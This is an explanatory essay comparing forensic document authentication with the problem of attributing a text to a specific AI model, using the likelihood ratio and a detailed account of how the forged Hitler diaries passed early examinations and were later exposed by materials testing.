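# Verifying that a text came from a specific AI system: what document forensics offers and where it has no counterpart

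## What does it mean to authenticate a document, or a text from an AI system?

Authenticating a document means testing a claim about its origin, such as that a certain person wrote a will or that a letter is as old as its date suggests. Document examiners do this work for courts, archives and collectors. They check the disputed item, called the questioned document, against comparison samples, whose origin is supposedly known. In *Detecting Forgery*, a handbook of the field, Nickell (1996) traces rules for exposing forgeries to third-century Roman jurists.

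People now raise the same question about text from AI systems, such as when one person says a particular chatbot wrote a paragraph and another disagrees. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, call the task of tracing a text to a human or to one specific model "model sourcing". An examiner of paper documents would recognize most of the reasoning, but a model's text is a string of characters, with no paper or ink of its own.

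### Three kinds of evidence

An examiner can use a document's materials (paper, ink, thread, glue), its writing and content (handwriting, spelling, wording, facts), and its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has held it since. Nickell gives examples of each. A poem supposedly in Lord Byron's hand was on paper watermarked "1834", ten years after Byron died. The Beale papers, which describe a hidden treasure, include a letter dated 1822 that uses the word "stampeding", but "stampede" apparently did not appear in print before 1844. The dealer who acquired the Vinland Map, supposedly a fifteenth-century record of a Norse voyage to America, refused to name a source, and laboratory tests then found a twentieth-century pigment in the map.

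Provenance can itself be forged. A forger can make up bills of sale, pencil in a former collector's notes, or add repairs to make a sheet look old. Nickell quotes Roy L. Davids as saying that provenance can matter, "but it can never be unimpeachable".

Examiners look at all of this together because a forger may beat one kind of test. In the mid-1980s the document dealer Mark Hofmann produced two copies of the "Oath of a Free Man", the first text printed in America. No printed copy had ever been found. One scientist found that the ink had bonded to the paper as expected after about three hundred years, because Hofmann had aged it artificially. Printing experts caught the fake by its layout. The tails of letters such as j overlapped the tall letters in the line below, which cannot happen when a printer sets each line by hand in metal type.

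Examiners distinguish class characteristics, which many sources share, from individual characteristics, which belong to one source. Americans taught the Palmer style of penmanship learned to close the letter a at the top and bring the last stroke back down over the upstroke, so an a written that way in a ransom note is little help in finding the writer. An a that is open at the top and ends in a loop is more useful. Nickell cites the examiner Ordway Hilton, who thought that the most common error of unqualified examiners was to mistake a class characteristic for an individual one, because they didn't know the writing system it came from. Courts have convicted innocent people on such errors. Even careful examiners have to allow for the possibility that nobody can tell two people's natural writing apart. *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2021), a report from the US National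 Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this as a "chance match".

This mistake is just as easy to make with language models. A phrase that seems distinctive of one chatbot may be common to most of them, and we can only tell by measuring its use across many models.

The comparison samples need checking too. In one case that Nickell describes, the endorsements on a man's paychecks were not his. His wife had apparently signed for him when she cashed the checks on shopping trips. False comparison samples also helped the Hitler diaries pass their first examinations in 1983. Texts collected from the web as "outputs of model X" may likewise have come from another source.

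### What a date can rule out

There is no reliable direct test of paper's age. Werthmann, in *Zur Altersbestimmung von Papieren*, a lecture from BAM, the German federal laboratory for materials testing in Berlin, puts the error of carbon dating at more than fifty years, which is too coarse for modern sheets. Chemists can instead look for ingredients that came into use at a known time. European papermakers used only rag fibers until the mid-nineteenth century, when groundwood (wood ground mechanically into pulp) and then chemical wood pulps were introduced. Sizing, the treatment that keeps ink from spreading, also changed. Rosin with aluminum sulfate dates from 1806, and one synthetic type from the late 1950s. Such an ingredient sets an earliest possible date for an item, since the item cannot have been made before the ingredient existed.

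Werthmann gives the example of a violin offered at a high price as the work of Antonio Stradivari's workshop, with a label inside to certify it. The prospective buyer had doubts and took the label to BAM. It measured only a few square centimeters, and the chemists could remove only a tiny sample, but that was enough to identify groundwood fibers under a microscope. A Saxon weaver named Keller first made groundwood in the 1840s, and Stradivari died in 1737, so the label was made at least a century after his death. Werthmann concluded that the label was not original and that the violin presumably wasn't either. The violin could still be genuine, because somebody could have glued a new label into an old instrument.

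If the microscope had shown only rag, the label would have been consistent with Stradivari's workshop, but also with every other workshop of the period and with a forger who had cut a blank corner out of an old book. So the test could refute the claimed origin but not confirm it. Nickell's general rule is that what is wrong with a document counts for more than what is right. For example, a letter attributed to Thomas Jefferson on genuine eighteenth-century paper is still a forgery if the handwriting is Palmer style. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, likewise lists excluding a source among the few situations where an expert may give a categorical opinion.

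A refutation of this kind is only as reliable as the date it depends on. Nickell points out that people may have used a word for years before its first known appearance in print. "Stampeding" alone is therefore weaker evidence against the Beale papers than groundwood is against the label.

### The likelihood ratio

Most evidence neither excludes a source nor comes close to proving one, and examiners need a way to say how much it is worth. According to *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research on how to explain such evidence, the vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics favor the likelihood ratio. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if one account of the origin is true than if a rival account is:

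LR = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

Here E is the evidence, H1 and H2 are the two accounts, and the vertical bar means "given". A ratio above 1 favors H1, a ratio below 1 favors H2, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves matters where they were. The ratio then updates whatever odds a person gave to H1 beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

NIST illustrates the idea with a suicide note that only two brothers, one of them dead, could conceivably have written. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the note contains an odd form of the letter a, which appears in 60 of 100 comparable notes by the surviving brother and in 3 of 100 by the dead one. The likelihood ratio for the survivor as writer is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20. A detective who had put the odds on the survivor at 1 to 10 should raise them to 20 to 10, or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. A detective who had started at 1 to 100 should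 raise them only to 1 to 5, about 17%.

Both detectives heard the same figure from the same expert, but they still disagree about who probably wrote the note. A ratio of 20 doesn't mean that the survivor is twenty times more likely than the brother to have written it. The Forensic Science Regulator warns against that reading, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, and leaves the final judgment to the court, which has all the other evidence. According to CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, NIST similarly advises handwriting examiners to report relative probabilities and avoid naming one writer to the exclusion of all others.

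The same formula applies to the violin label. If a genuine Stradivari label cannot contain groundwood, finding it makes the top of the fraction zero, and the posterior odds are zero whatever the buyer believed before. With rag paper, the top would be close to 1, but so would the bottom if competent forgers generally use old paper, and the buyer's odds would barely change. Class characteristics give weak ratios for the same reason.

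In practice, the numbers are often unavailable. NIST concedes that handwriting examiners may have no way to calculate either probability and may be able to judge only that one is much larger than the other. The ratio also depends on the choice of H2. The same handwritten letter "a" can give one ratio if H2 is "the dead brother wrote it" and another if H2 is "some stranger wrote it."

### How a language model produces a text

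A language model builds a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) set during training. After "The violin was made in", the model might give 50% to "Cremona", 20% to "Italy", 10% to "the", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing is called sampling. A number called the seed determines the draws, so a different seed can produce a different text.

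"Everything so far" includes the visible answer, the user's prompt and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions that the service's operator puts before the conversation and that users mostly never see. It may also include documents that the system has looked up. Pang and colleagues write the probability of an output y as P(y | x, E, M, T, θ), where x is the user's input, E is any outside material (not the evidence E of the likelihood ratio), M is the model, T is its training data and θ is its weights. After training, T matters only through θ. But x and E can change from one conversation to the next, so the same weights can produce a stiff legal memo in one product and chatty sales talk in another.

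A model has no single answer to a prompt that an examiner could compare with the questioned text. Different models can also produce identical text, and often will for a reply as short as "Yes, that's right". Any particular long text is very improbable even for the model that wrote it. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the whole passage had a probability of about 1 in 10^60. A tiny probability under model X is therefore no evidence against model X. The relevant measure is again the likelihood ratio, which compares the text's probability under model X with its probability under the rival account. When no marker is present, Pang and colleagues' rule for model sourcing is to choose the candidate that makes the text most probable. This rule always picks a candidate, even when the real source is not among them.

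Pang and colleagues also describe methods that require preparation. A provider can add a marker during training or generation and look for it later, much as a paper mill watermarks its paper. The researchers call attribution by marker deterministic and attribution from the finished text probabilistic. This distinction is probably too sharp, since their own formula for detecting a marker also gives a probability.

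### What "this came from model X" can mean

People who say that a text came from a model may be making any of several claims, some much more specific than others.

| Level | Example of the claim | A rival account |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A model made by Anthropic wrote this | Another company's model wrote it, or a person did |
| Family | A Claude Opus model wrote this | A model from another of Anthropic's lines wrote it |
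| Version | Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this | An earlier or later Opus wrote it |
| Deployment | A bank's help chat, running Opus 5.5, wrote this | Opus 5.5 wrote it in some other product |
| Conversation | The bank's chat wrote this to a certain customer on March 3 | The chat wrote it to someone else, or on another day |

Evidence for a broad claim does not by itself support a narrower one. In a comparable example from the Forensic Science Regulator, an expert may be able to identify a fragment as typical bottle glass without being able to say which bottle it came from. Ruling out the broad claim, however, also rules out the narrower one. If no Claude model wrote a text, it did not come from the bank's Claude-based chat on March 3 or any other day. Open-weight models complicate authentication because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A text can come from such a model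 without passing through the developer's servers, and whoever ran the model may have altered the weights first.

A correct answer at the level of the conversation can still mislead about who composed the text. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to treat where a trace came from and what somebody did as separate questions. NIST makes a related distinction between a document's authorship, which is the origin of its content, and its writership, which concerns whose handwriting is on the page. A secretary who takes dictation is the writer of a letter but not its author. Likewise, when a user composes a paragraph and tells a chatbot to repeat it word for word, the model generates every token of the user's text.

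### Three disputes

Sometimes a person writes or doctors a text and blames it on a model, perhaps to embarrass the developer or to support a legal claim. This is ordinary forgery, and the developer would like to answer it as BAM answered the violin seller, by pointing to something in the text that the model could not have produced. Style seldom provides such evidence, because sampling gives almost every string some probability above zero unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. A text can therefore look very unlike model X's usual output even though model X could have produced it.

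In the opposite dispute, somebody denies a real output. A student says that no chatbot wrote the essay, or a company says that its help chat never promised the refund. Nickell handled a similar dispute over a paper document for an attorney whose client denied having cosigned it with her husband. Nickell compared the signature under a microscope with those on her canceled checks and found it authentic. Comparison with known samples might help in the student's case. It helps much less in the company's case, because the company may admit that its chat runs model X and deny only this one conversation. Both accounts then involve the same kind of text from the same model, so the likelihood ratio from style is about 1.

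In a third kind of dispute, a seller charges for access to one model but secretly runs a cheaper one. This is like selling a violin with a false Stradivari label, except that the buyer of a model can keep requesting new text to test. Document examiners do something similar when they have a suspect write out a set passage, but the suspect may disguise the handwriting. Likewise, a dishonest seller who recognizes the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one.

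Because the rival accounts differ, the same finding can be strong evidence in one of these disputes and worthless in another. For example, a phrase that most chatbots overuse and students hardly ever write would count heavily against the student, but it wouldn't help the customer who suspects a swapped model, since the cheap model would use the phrase too.

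## How did the Hitler diaries pass their first examinations?

On April 25, 1983, the West German magazine Stern presented what it said were Adolf Hitler's private diaries to more than 200 journalists in Hamburg. Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had written them in school notebooks and stained the pages with tea. Yet three handwriting examinations the year before had supported Stern's claim, and two days before the press conference a famous British historian had vouched for the diaries in The Times.

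### The purchase and the plane crash

Gerd Heidemann, a Stern reporter, began collecting the diaries from Kujau in 1981. He carried the company's cash in suitcases to pay for them and kept some of it for himself. Stern spent more than 9.3 million marks on 62 volumes, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Stern präsentiert die „Hitler-Tagebücher“ (April 1983)*. That was about $3.8 million at the time.

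The diaries came with a partly true story about their origin. Harris's *Selling Hitler* recounts that a transport plane carrying trunks out of Hitler's Berlin bunker crashed near the village of Boernersdorf, close to the Czech border, on April 21, 1945. Hitler's pilot, Hans Baur, later recalled Hitler's distress at losing "all my private archives". Heidemann found the crash site and the victims' graves. Villagers had supposedly salvaged the diaries from the wreck, and Kujau claimed that his brother in East Germany was getting them out to the West.

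The crash provided almost no evidence that the diaries were genuine. Baur had described Hitler's reaction in a book, which a forger could read as easily as a reporter could, so the likelihood ratio from this part of the story was close to 1. The more important question was where the notebooks had been since 1945. When another Stern writer recorded the story of the find in early 1983, Heidemann could describe the evacuation, the crash and the salvage, but not the next thirty-odd years, before the books started to arrive in Hamburg. He said that filling this gap would endanger his informants.

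Secrecy suited nearly everyone involved. Stern wanted to protect its scoop and believed that exposure might get the supplier's brother killed. Heidemann's contract let him keep his source's name secret. When managers discussed expert tests in March 1982, they had no doubts about the diaries and, by Harris's account, wanted the tests only to use against critics.

Thomas Walde, the head of Stern's history department, and Wilfried Sorge, a manager at its publishing house, arranged the tests. They thought it too risky to hand over a whole volume, so Stern cut one page from a volume about Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who flew to Scotland in 1941. The page held a draft of the Nazi Party's announcement of the flight, a text that historians already knew. Stern passed it off as a loose document from a larger find, and nobody told the examiners that any diaries existed.

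### Three handwriting reports

In April 1982 Stern gave the Hess page and three other supposed Hitler documents to West Germany's Federal Archives in Koblenz. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, the archivist Henke recalls that he could do little with scattered sheets that weren't tied to any file or office, and he advised Stern to consult handwriting and scientific experts. The archives forwarded the four documents to the state police of Rhineland-Palatinate, who had helped with historical handwriting before.

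Walde and Sorge meanwhile hired two retired experts. Max Frei-Sulzer had run the forensic department of the Zurich police, but he specialized in biological traces such as pollen and fibers, not handwriting. Ordway Hilton, the American examiner whose warning about class characteristics Nickell cites, had worked for the New York police for almost thirty years but could not read German. Both men received the Hess page and a telegram supposedly from Hitler to the Hungarian ruler, Admiral Horthy.

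Kujau had written every document in question. The comparison samples were more varied:

| Examiner and date of report | Documents in question | Genuine samples | Samples forged by Kujau | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton, May 11, 1982 | Hess page and Horthy telegram, both originals | Three photocopies from the Federal Archives | Four originals from Heidemann's collection: a 1943 promotion of General von Kleist and three signed photographs | Hitler wrote both |
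| Rhineland-Palatinate police, May 25, 1982 | Hess page as a photocopy; originals of a telegram to Franco, speech notes and a letter to Goering | Five originals from the Federal Archives | None | The three originals were genuine "with a probability bordering on certainty"; the Hess page was "highly probable" |
| Frei-Sulzer, June 11, 1982 | Hess page and Horthy telegram, first as photocopies, later as originals | Copies of the samples that the police had, and originals that he viewed in Koblenz | The same four that Hilton had | "No doubt" that Hitler wrote both |

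Popular accounts often blur these differences. DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023) names the Rhineland-Palatinate police among those who confirmed the diaries, then adds that Kujau had written some of the experts' comparison samples, which suggests that the police used forged samples too. But Henke, whose archives put the package together, describes its samples as actual Hitler autographs from the archives' own holdings. Harris, who had access to the trial evidence and to Stern's internal inquiry, says none of Heidemann's fakes were among them. So forged samples may help to explain Hilton's and Frei-Sulzer's mistakes, but not the police report.

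There is no sign that anyone planted the forgeries. Walde told investigators that he and Sorge had organized the tests themselves and asked Heidemann for material. They then failed to keep his collection separate from the archives' copies.

### What a match with a forged sample proves

Hilton wrote that the Hess page was by "the same person who prepared all of the known writings", but two people had prepared them. Hitler had written three of Hilton's seven samples and Kujau the other four. Hilton also found the signature on the Horthy telegram typical of Hitler's signatures from 1940, and he cited those on the photographs and the Kleist promotion as examples. He was right that these signatures matched the one on the telegram, but Kujau had written all of them.

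A handwriting match is evidence that the same person wrote two things, but it doesn't identify that person. If we were certain that one person signed both the telegram and the photographs, the probability that Hitler signed the telegram would equal the probability that he signed the photographs. Evidence that the writer was Hitler has to come from the history of the samples, and here the samples came from the same dealer as the documents in question.

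Through a microscope, Hilton saw that the cross-stroke of the A in "Adolf" slanted downward in the archives' photocopies and ran level in Heidemann's originals. Harris says that Hilton paid little attention to this, since signatures change over the years and the originals were all dated at least four years later than the photocopies. That explanation was reasonable, but the later samples were also the ones from Heidemann, so a second writer would have produced the same pattern. A signature from the 1940s with a reliable provenance could have helped him tell which explanation was right, but he didn't have one.

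Hilton's ignorance of German made things worse. The features he listed for the Hess page included missing lower loops, flattened small letters and breaks within words. Some of these may have been class characteristics of the old German script, but Hilton was poorly placed to tell because he couldn't read it. As Hensher points out in *Hitler's Handwriting*, few people could by the 1970s, and this helped the trade in forged Nazi papers generally.

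The police result is harder to explain. Harris thinks that the examiner, a Herr Huebner, hurried through a routine request with only a little writing to examine. He had the longest text only as a photocopy. Kujau could also write in Hitler's hand at close to his own normal speed, which avoids the tremors of slow copying. Henke calls the imitation a seeming "masterpiece", but others thought it was poor. In *Hitler's Diaries*, the autograph dealer Charles Hamilton told Time that the letters in the pages he had seen looked "drawn, not written", and Hensher reports that the examiner Kenneth Rendell later found striking differences in the capitals E, H and K. Rendell and Hamilton had the advantage of seeing diary pages when forgery was already considered possible, while Huebner had no particular reason to suspect it.

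But he should have considered it, because forgeries of Hitler's handwriting were common. Hamilton reckoned that Hitler's autograph was forged more often than anyone else's, and that he saw about a dozen fakes a year. When forgeries are this common, a practiced imitator is the serious alternative to Hitler as the writer, and such an imitator will have copied the very features that an examiner looks for. Finding those features is therefore only modest evidence that Hitler wrote the text, even when every comparison sample is genuine.

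### Why three reports were not three confirmations

Stern's history department opened champagne when the police result arrived. The magazine already had Hilton's report, and Frei-Sulzer's followed soon after, so it could say that experts in three countries agreed.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether the experts would have made their mistakes separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each examiner always passes a genuine page and passes a skilled forgery 1 time in 20. If their errors are unrelated, all three will pass the forgery only once in 8,000 times, which gives a combined likelihood ratio of 8,000 in favor of Hitler. Now suppose that once a forgery has fooled the first examiner, the second and third each have an 80% chance of passing it too. The probability that all three pass it is then

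0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032

and the combined ratio is 1 / 0.032, or about 31. One report alone would have given 20.

Stern's case was much closer to the second calculation. All three examiners looked at the same Hess page, and every other document in question was by the same forger. Their genuine samples all came from the Federal Archives, and Hilton and Frei-Sulzer had the same four fakes. An imitation that fooled one examiner was likely to fool the others. People still found the agreement convincing, as they usually do. Henke writes that, after the police result, he was not astonished to hear that an American and a Swiss expert had reached the same conclusion.

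The reports also covered very little of what Stern was about to publish. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New twist swells uproar over alleged Hitler diaries*, Hans Booms, the head of the Federal Archives, said that only one of eight documents submitted to his office appeared to come from the diaries. Henke counts four documents in the handwriting test and nine in a later laboratory test, but the Hess page was the only diary page in either. Even if Hitler had written that page, some sixty volumes would have remained untested.

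### The warning of March 28, 1983

Frei-Sulzer had told Walde not to bother testing the paper, because modern technology could make paper look any age. But a test might have found an ingredient that was too recent, like the groundwood in the violin label.

Henke did want a laboratory test, and nine documents went to the federal police in July 1982. They included the Hess page, the Horthy telegram and Heidemann's four comparison samples. The police laboratory was busy with terrorism cases, so Heidemann, Henke and one of Henke's colleagues did not hear from its expert, Louis Werner, until March 28, 1983.

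Accounts differ on how much doubt Werner expressed to them. Henke remembers him saying that at least one sheet might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime, and that he wanted a paper chemist's opinion before deciding. In Harris's version, Werner thought at least six of the nine documents were forgeries. He had apparently found a postwar whitener in several of them, including the Horthy telegram and all three signed photographs, and recent glue in the Kleist promotion. He was undecided about the Hess page, and testing it further would mean cutting into it.

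If Harris is right, the warning should have discredited two of the three handwriting reports. Werner had cast doubt on all four samples from Heidemann's collection, and on one of the two documents that Hilton and Frei-Sulzer had each attributed to Hitler. Both men had also found that the same person wrote the Hess page and the telegram. If the telegram was a forgery, that finding was evidence that the forger had also written the Hess page.

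Walde and Heidemann reasoned that three handwriting experts had already settled the matter, so Werner must have made a mistake, the papers had picked up whitener in transit, or a few dubious items had got mixed in with the genuine ones. Heidemann telephoned Kujau, who assured him that whitener had been in use since 1915. The two journalists arranged another test but told neither Stern's editors nor its management what Werner had said.

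### Trevor-Roper and the sixty volumes

Eleven days later Hugh Trevor-Roper, the author of *The Last Days of Hitler* and a director of Times Newspapers, went to a bank in Zurich to look at the diaries for Rupert Murdoch, the company's owner. He arrived doubtful. On the plane he had read Stern's summary of the Hess volume, in which Hitler approved Hess's flight in advance, and thought it was rubbish.

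In the bank Trevor-Roper found 58 volumes stacked more than two feet high, along with paintings, letters and a helmet that Hitler had supposedly worn in the First World War. By his own admission he did not read German easily, and he could not read the script at all, so he relied on Stern's staff to translate. They showed him the three handwriting reports and told him that chemical tests had dated the paper to the right period. No test had shown this, though the men may not have known about Werner's warning. They also told him that Stern knew who had supplied the diaries, but only Heidemann had dealt with Kujau. That afternoon Trevor-Roper telephoned the editor of The Times and said he thought the diaries were genuine.

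The quantity impressed him most. He asked himself why anyone would forge sixty volumes when six would have done. In his article for The Times on April 23, he argued more carefully that a forger might manage single documents, but a coherent archive covering 35 years would be far harder to make and would give critics too many points to attack.

A long text that survives a thorough check deserves more trust than a short one, because every extra page is another chance for a forger to make a mistake. But nobody had yet checked the sixty volumes thoroughly. Trevor-Roper had scarcely read an entry, Stern's own staff had studied only the Hess volume closely, and at least twenty volumes had not even been transcribed.

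He also misjudged what a forger would want. Stern paid by the volume, so sixty volumes served Kujau's purpose much better than six. In the summer of 1981 Kujau bought 22 blank notebooks in East Berlin for 77 marks. By that August Stern was paying 200,000 marks for each finished diary, though Heidemann kept some of the money. The original estimate had been 27 volumes, but more kept appearing as long as Stern kept paying.

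Nor was the labor as forbidding as it looked. Clifford Irving, who had forged an autobiography of the billionaire Howard Hughes in 1971, remarked that "once you can do one page, you can do twenty". A respected firm of handwriting examiners had declared that forging that whole manuscript would be beyond human ability. And in 1968 the owners of The Sunday Times had put down £100,000 for diaries of Mussolini that turned out to be the work of an Italian woman and her elderly mother. When the reporter Phillip Knightley reminded Trevor-Roper that those had run to thirty volumes, he was unmoved. (Bulk is even weaker evidence for a text that a language model could have written, since a model can produce sixty volumes with hardly any labor at all.)

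Other people then treated Trevor-Roper's opinion as evidence. Gerhard Weinberg, an American historian, had examined the diaries for Newsweek on April 12 and leaned toward accepting them, partly because he thought no sane forger would risk hundreds of signatures. Ten days later, reporters showed him Trevor-Roper's article at an airport. Its certainty surprised him, but he supposed that Trevor-Roper must know something he didn't, and he became more confident himself. But both men had seen the same diaries in the same bank and read the same three reports.

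By then Trevor-Roper was losing confidence. At the opera on the evening of April 22, with his article already going to press, he began to worry about a letter in Heidemann's collection. Hitler had supposedly written it in 1908 to a girl he admired, and it fitted a published memoir a little too neatly. It was also odd that the letter was among Hitler's papers and not the girl's. He decided that a forger would write continuously about the years when Hitler's movements were well documented in public, and would otherwise stick to isolated episodes that he could look up. The diaries followed this pattern, running continuously from 1932 with only scattered episodes before that.

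In Zurich he had considered only how well the archive fitted a genuine Hitler diary. Now he also considered how well it fitted a forgery, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and found that it fitted very well.

On April 24 Trevor-Roper questioned Heidemann in a Hamburg hotel for more than an hour and heard what he counted as a third version of how the diaries had reached Stern. At the press conference the next morning he said he had misunderstood how firmly the evidence tied the documents to the plane, and he regretted that normal historical checks had given way to the demands of a scoop. Weinberg pointed out that, apart from a single page, the handwriting reports dealt with documents other than the diaries. The press kit included a chemist's finding that two blank diary pages contained no whitener but left out the same chemist's finding of whitener in a telegram from the same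 collection.

One of Stern's lawyers decided that only a quick, definitive judgment could help the magazine now. Henke, who had come to Hamburg to make sure nobody thought the Federal Archives had approved the diaries, told Stern to stop giving him isolated sheets. He chose three complete volumes and took them back to Koblenz that night.

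## How were the diaries exposed?

On May 6, 1983, eleven days after Stern's press conference, the West German government announced that the diaries were postwar forgeries. By then two federal laboratories had tested the materials of three volumes, and two archivists had checked the contents of seven. In New York, the handwriting expert Kenneth Rendell had compared another volume with genuine samples, letter by letter.

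### Thread, gauze and cover boards

The three volumes tested were dated 1934, 1941 and 1943. The federal police examined them in Wiesbaden, and BAM, which had also exposed the violin label, took samples for its own tests in Berlin. BAM's chemists, whose work Werthmann describes, could remove only tiny amounts of material, so they had to choose their tests carefully.

| Sample | Method | Finding | What follows |
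|---|---|---|---|
| Writing paper | Ultraviolet light | A weak glow in the 1934 volume and a strong one in the other two | The paper probably contained a whitener, which mills used on an industrial scale only after 1945 |
| Cover boards | Microscope | Semi-chemical wood pulp in the 1934 and 1941 volumes | German factories first produced this pulp in quantity in the mid-to-late 1950s |
| White sewing threads | Microscope, solvents, melting point and infrared spectroscopy | Perlon, a synthetic fiber similar to nylon, in all three volumes | Impossible in 1934, unlikely in 1941 and 1943 |
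| White binding gauze | Identification of the fibers | Viscose in the 1934 and 1943 volumes, viscose with polyester in the 1941 volume | Viscose fits the period, but production of polyester began in 1953 |
| Papers and red seal cord | Microscope for the fibers, X-ray analysis for the mineral fillers in the papers | Fibers with no useful date, and fillers that were usual at the time | Nothing |

The fibers and fillers in the writing paper were consistent with a notebook from the 1930s. If BAM had tested nothing else, Stern could truthfully have reported that federal chemists had found the paper consistent with the period.

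To make semi-chemical pulp, a mill softens wood with chemicals and then separates the fibers mechanically. Researchers in Europe, America and Russia had described such pulps in the 1920s and 1930s, but only from laboratory work and trial runs. Werthmann was therefore certain that the boards of the 1934 and 1941 volumes were too recent.

Perlon was equally strong evidence against the 1934 volume, because the first German patent on making it dates from June 1938. The polyester ruled out a date of 1941, because chemists in England, then at war with Germany, were only starting to experiment with it that year. The first factory opened in North Yorkshire in 1953.

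The case against the 1943 volume was weaker. Its gauze was plain viscose, and Werthmann reports no semi-chemical pulp in its boards. The remaining evidence was the glow of the paper and the Perlon thread, and a German plant had been making fine Perlon thread on a small scale since 1940. Either finding was possible in a notebook from 1943, but together they were still strong evidence of a later date. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1 in 200 German notebooks in 1943 had a whitener in the paper, 1 in 100 had Perlon thread, and the two were unrelated, then 1 in 20,000 had both. If half of the notebooks on sale around 1980 had both, the likelihood ratio in favor of the later date is 10,000.

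It would be lower if Hitler's staff had bought stationery from a supplier trying out new materials, because a notebook with one of these materials would then be more likely to have the other. But Harris describes the paper as poor quality, which does not suggest a special supplier.

The whitener was harder to explain away than the boards, thread and gauze because it was in the paper that carried the writing. The other materials were all part of the binding, and someone could have rebound an old diary after the war.

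### The argument about whiteners

A whitener, or optical brightener, absorbs ultraviolet light and gives off blue light. This makes paper look whiter in daylight and glow under an ultraviolet lamp.

When Stern learned of the first results, its staff tried to show that whiteners were older than the chemists thought. Harris recounts that Henri Nannen, the magazine's founder, spent a night reading chemistry books and found a prewar entry for a substance called "blankit". A contact at the chemical company Bayer told another journalist that paper whitened with "blankophor" might have existed as an experiment in the 1930s. Heidemann drove to Bavaria to look for prewar samples at a printing works that the SS had once run.

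They were right that fluorescent substances existed before the war. According to Werthmann, chemists knew of natural ones such as aesculin before 1930, but these faded in light, washed out and did not bind to paper fibers. Soap makers adopted other whiteners early on. Ultrasan, a synthetic whitener for paper pulp, was described in 1941, and laboratories apparently tried it soon afterward.

But none of this helped Stern much, because ordinary notebooks almost never contained a whitener before 1945, and a laboratory trial in 1941 could not explain one in a diary dated 1934. Stern had been buying diaries for two years when Julius Grant, the forensic scientist who had exposed the forged Mussolini diaries, tested two more volumes for The Sunday Times and found postwar whitener within five hours.

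Popular accounts give more exact dates. Harris says the whitener did not exist before 1955, while Dummies, a publisher of how-to guides, and Crime Library, a true-crime website, both give 1954. These dates are close to Werthmann's general remark that industrial production began in the 1950s, but they confuse the product's spread with its invention, so a single laboratory paper from 1941 could disprove them.

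Other details have also changed in the retelling. According to the Dummies account, viscose did not exist in the 1940s, but BAM found it in two volumes and thought it perfectly possible for the time. Harris puts the viscose and polyester in the red threads of the seals, although BAM could not date the seal cord and found the polyester in the gauze. In his list of the paper's ingredients, "coniferous wood, grass and foliage", the word "foliage" is probably a mistranslation of *Laubholz*, the German for hardwood, which literally means "leaf wood". Even BAM, in a short history of its own work, now describes binding with plastic threads as a purely postwar technique, a slightly stronger claim than Werthmann's conclusion about Perlon.

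The police laboratory ran its own tests, and *Diaries ‘forgeries’* (The Press, 1983), a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, credited the police alone. *The Pursuit of Fakery* (Shell, 1983), a magazine article on forgery detection, reports that police chemists confirmed the whitener by chemical separation, which is better evidence than a glow, and found a postwar ingredient in the glue.

The labels on the covers were typed on a machine of the right age, an Adler Klein II made between 1925 and 1934. This proved little, because a forger can buy an old typewriter. But according to Harris, the labels on the 1934 and 1941 volumes came from the same machine and showed no difference in the wear of its type, so somebody had probably typed them in quick succession.

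### Did the ink show that the writing was recent?

Many retellings add that a test of the ink dated the writing to the previous year or two. That result did not come from BAM. Werthmann reports no test of the diaries' ink, and explains that the samples were too small for further tests of dyes and other ingredients.

The ink dating in Werthmann's lecture concerns a different forgery, a supposedly unknown Schubert symphony. Its finder had twelve bundles of orchestral parts, apparently copied out in the late nineteenth century. Some pages were photocopies touched up in ink. An examiner separated this ink into its dyes and compared the pattern with those of ninety other inks. The pattern closely resembled that of an ink that had probably been on sale since about 1964. The parts also contained a correction fluid from about 1970, and the finder responded with a new story about the symphony's origin.

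This method gives an earliest possible date for the ink's formula. It cannot distinguish a page written in 1965 from one written in 1980 with the same ink. To learn when someone wrote a page, an examiner has to measure how the ink has changed since it reached the paper.

Shell reported in September 1983 that a "third chemical test" by the police had supposedly shown that the ink in two of the three volumes was no more than two years old. Three years later Harris described the test as measuring "the evaporation of chloride" and gave the ink's age as under two years in the 1941 volume about Hess and under twelve months in the 1943 volume. Crime Library applies the shorter figure to all the diaries, and the Dummies version changes chloride to chlorine.

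Chloride in ink is part of a salt, and salts do not evaporate from a page. Examiners did have a chloride test, but it measured how far the ions had spread sideways from the pen stroke into the surrounding paper. Antonio Cantu, a former head of ink and paper analysis at the US Treasury, told Shell that this migration could help date documents up to ten years old. He thought it would have exposed the diaries even if Kujau had used old paper and old ink. So "evaporation" is probably a garbled version of "migration".

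It is also unclear when the police had this result. In Harris's version, Hans Booms, the head of the Federal Archives, gave the figures to Stern's lawyers on the morning of May 6. But according to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*, Booms told a press conference the same day that the forgeries dated from about 1964. He is unlikely to have said this if he had just read a report that put the writing in 1981 or later. Time's list of what the police had analyzed includes paper, covers, bindings, labels and glue, but not ink.

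Henke writes that the laboratories found that the ink dated from after the early 1940s, so they probably examined it in some way. The two-year figure also fits what we know of Kujau, who bought a batch of blank notebooks in the summer of 1981. But he had confessed by the time Shell's article appeared, so the match supports the test only if the laboratory had its figure before the confession. None of these accounts gives a margin of error. It is reasonable to believe the ink was modern, but the claim that chemists dated the writing to within a year or two is much less secure than the finding of polyester in the gauze.

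### What the archivists found

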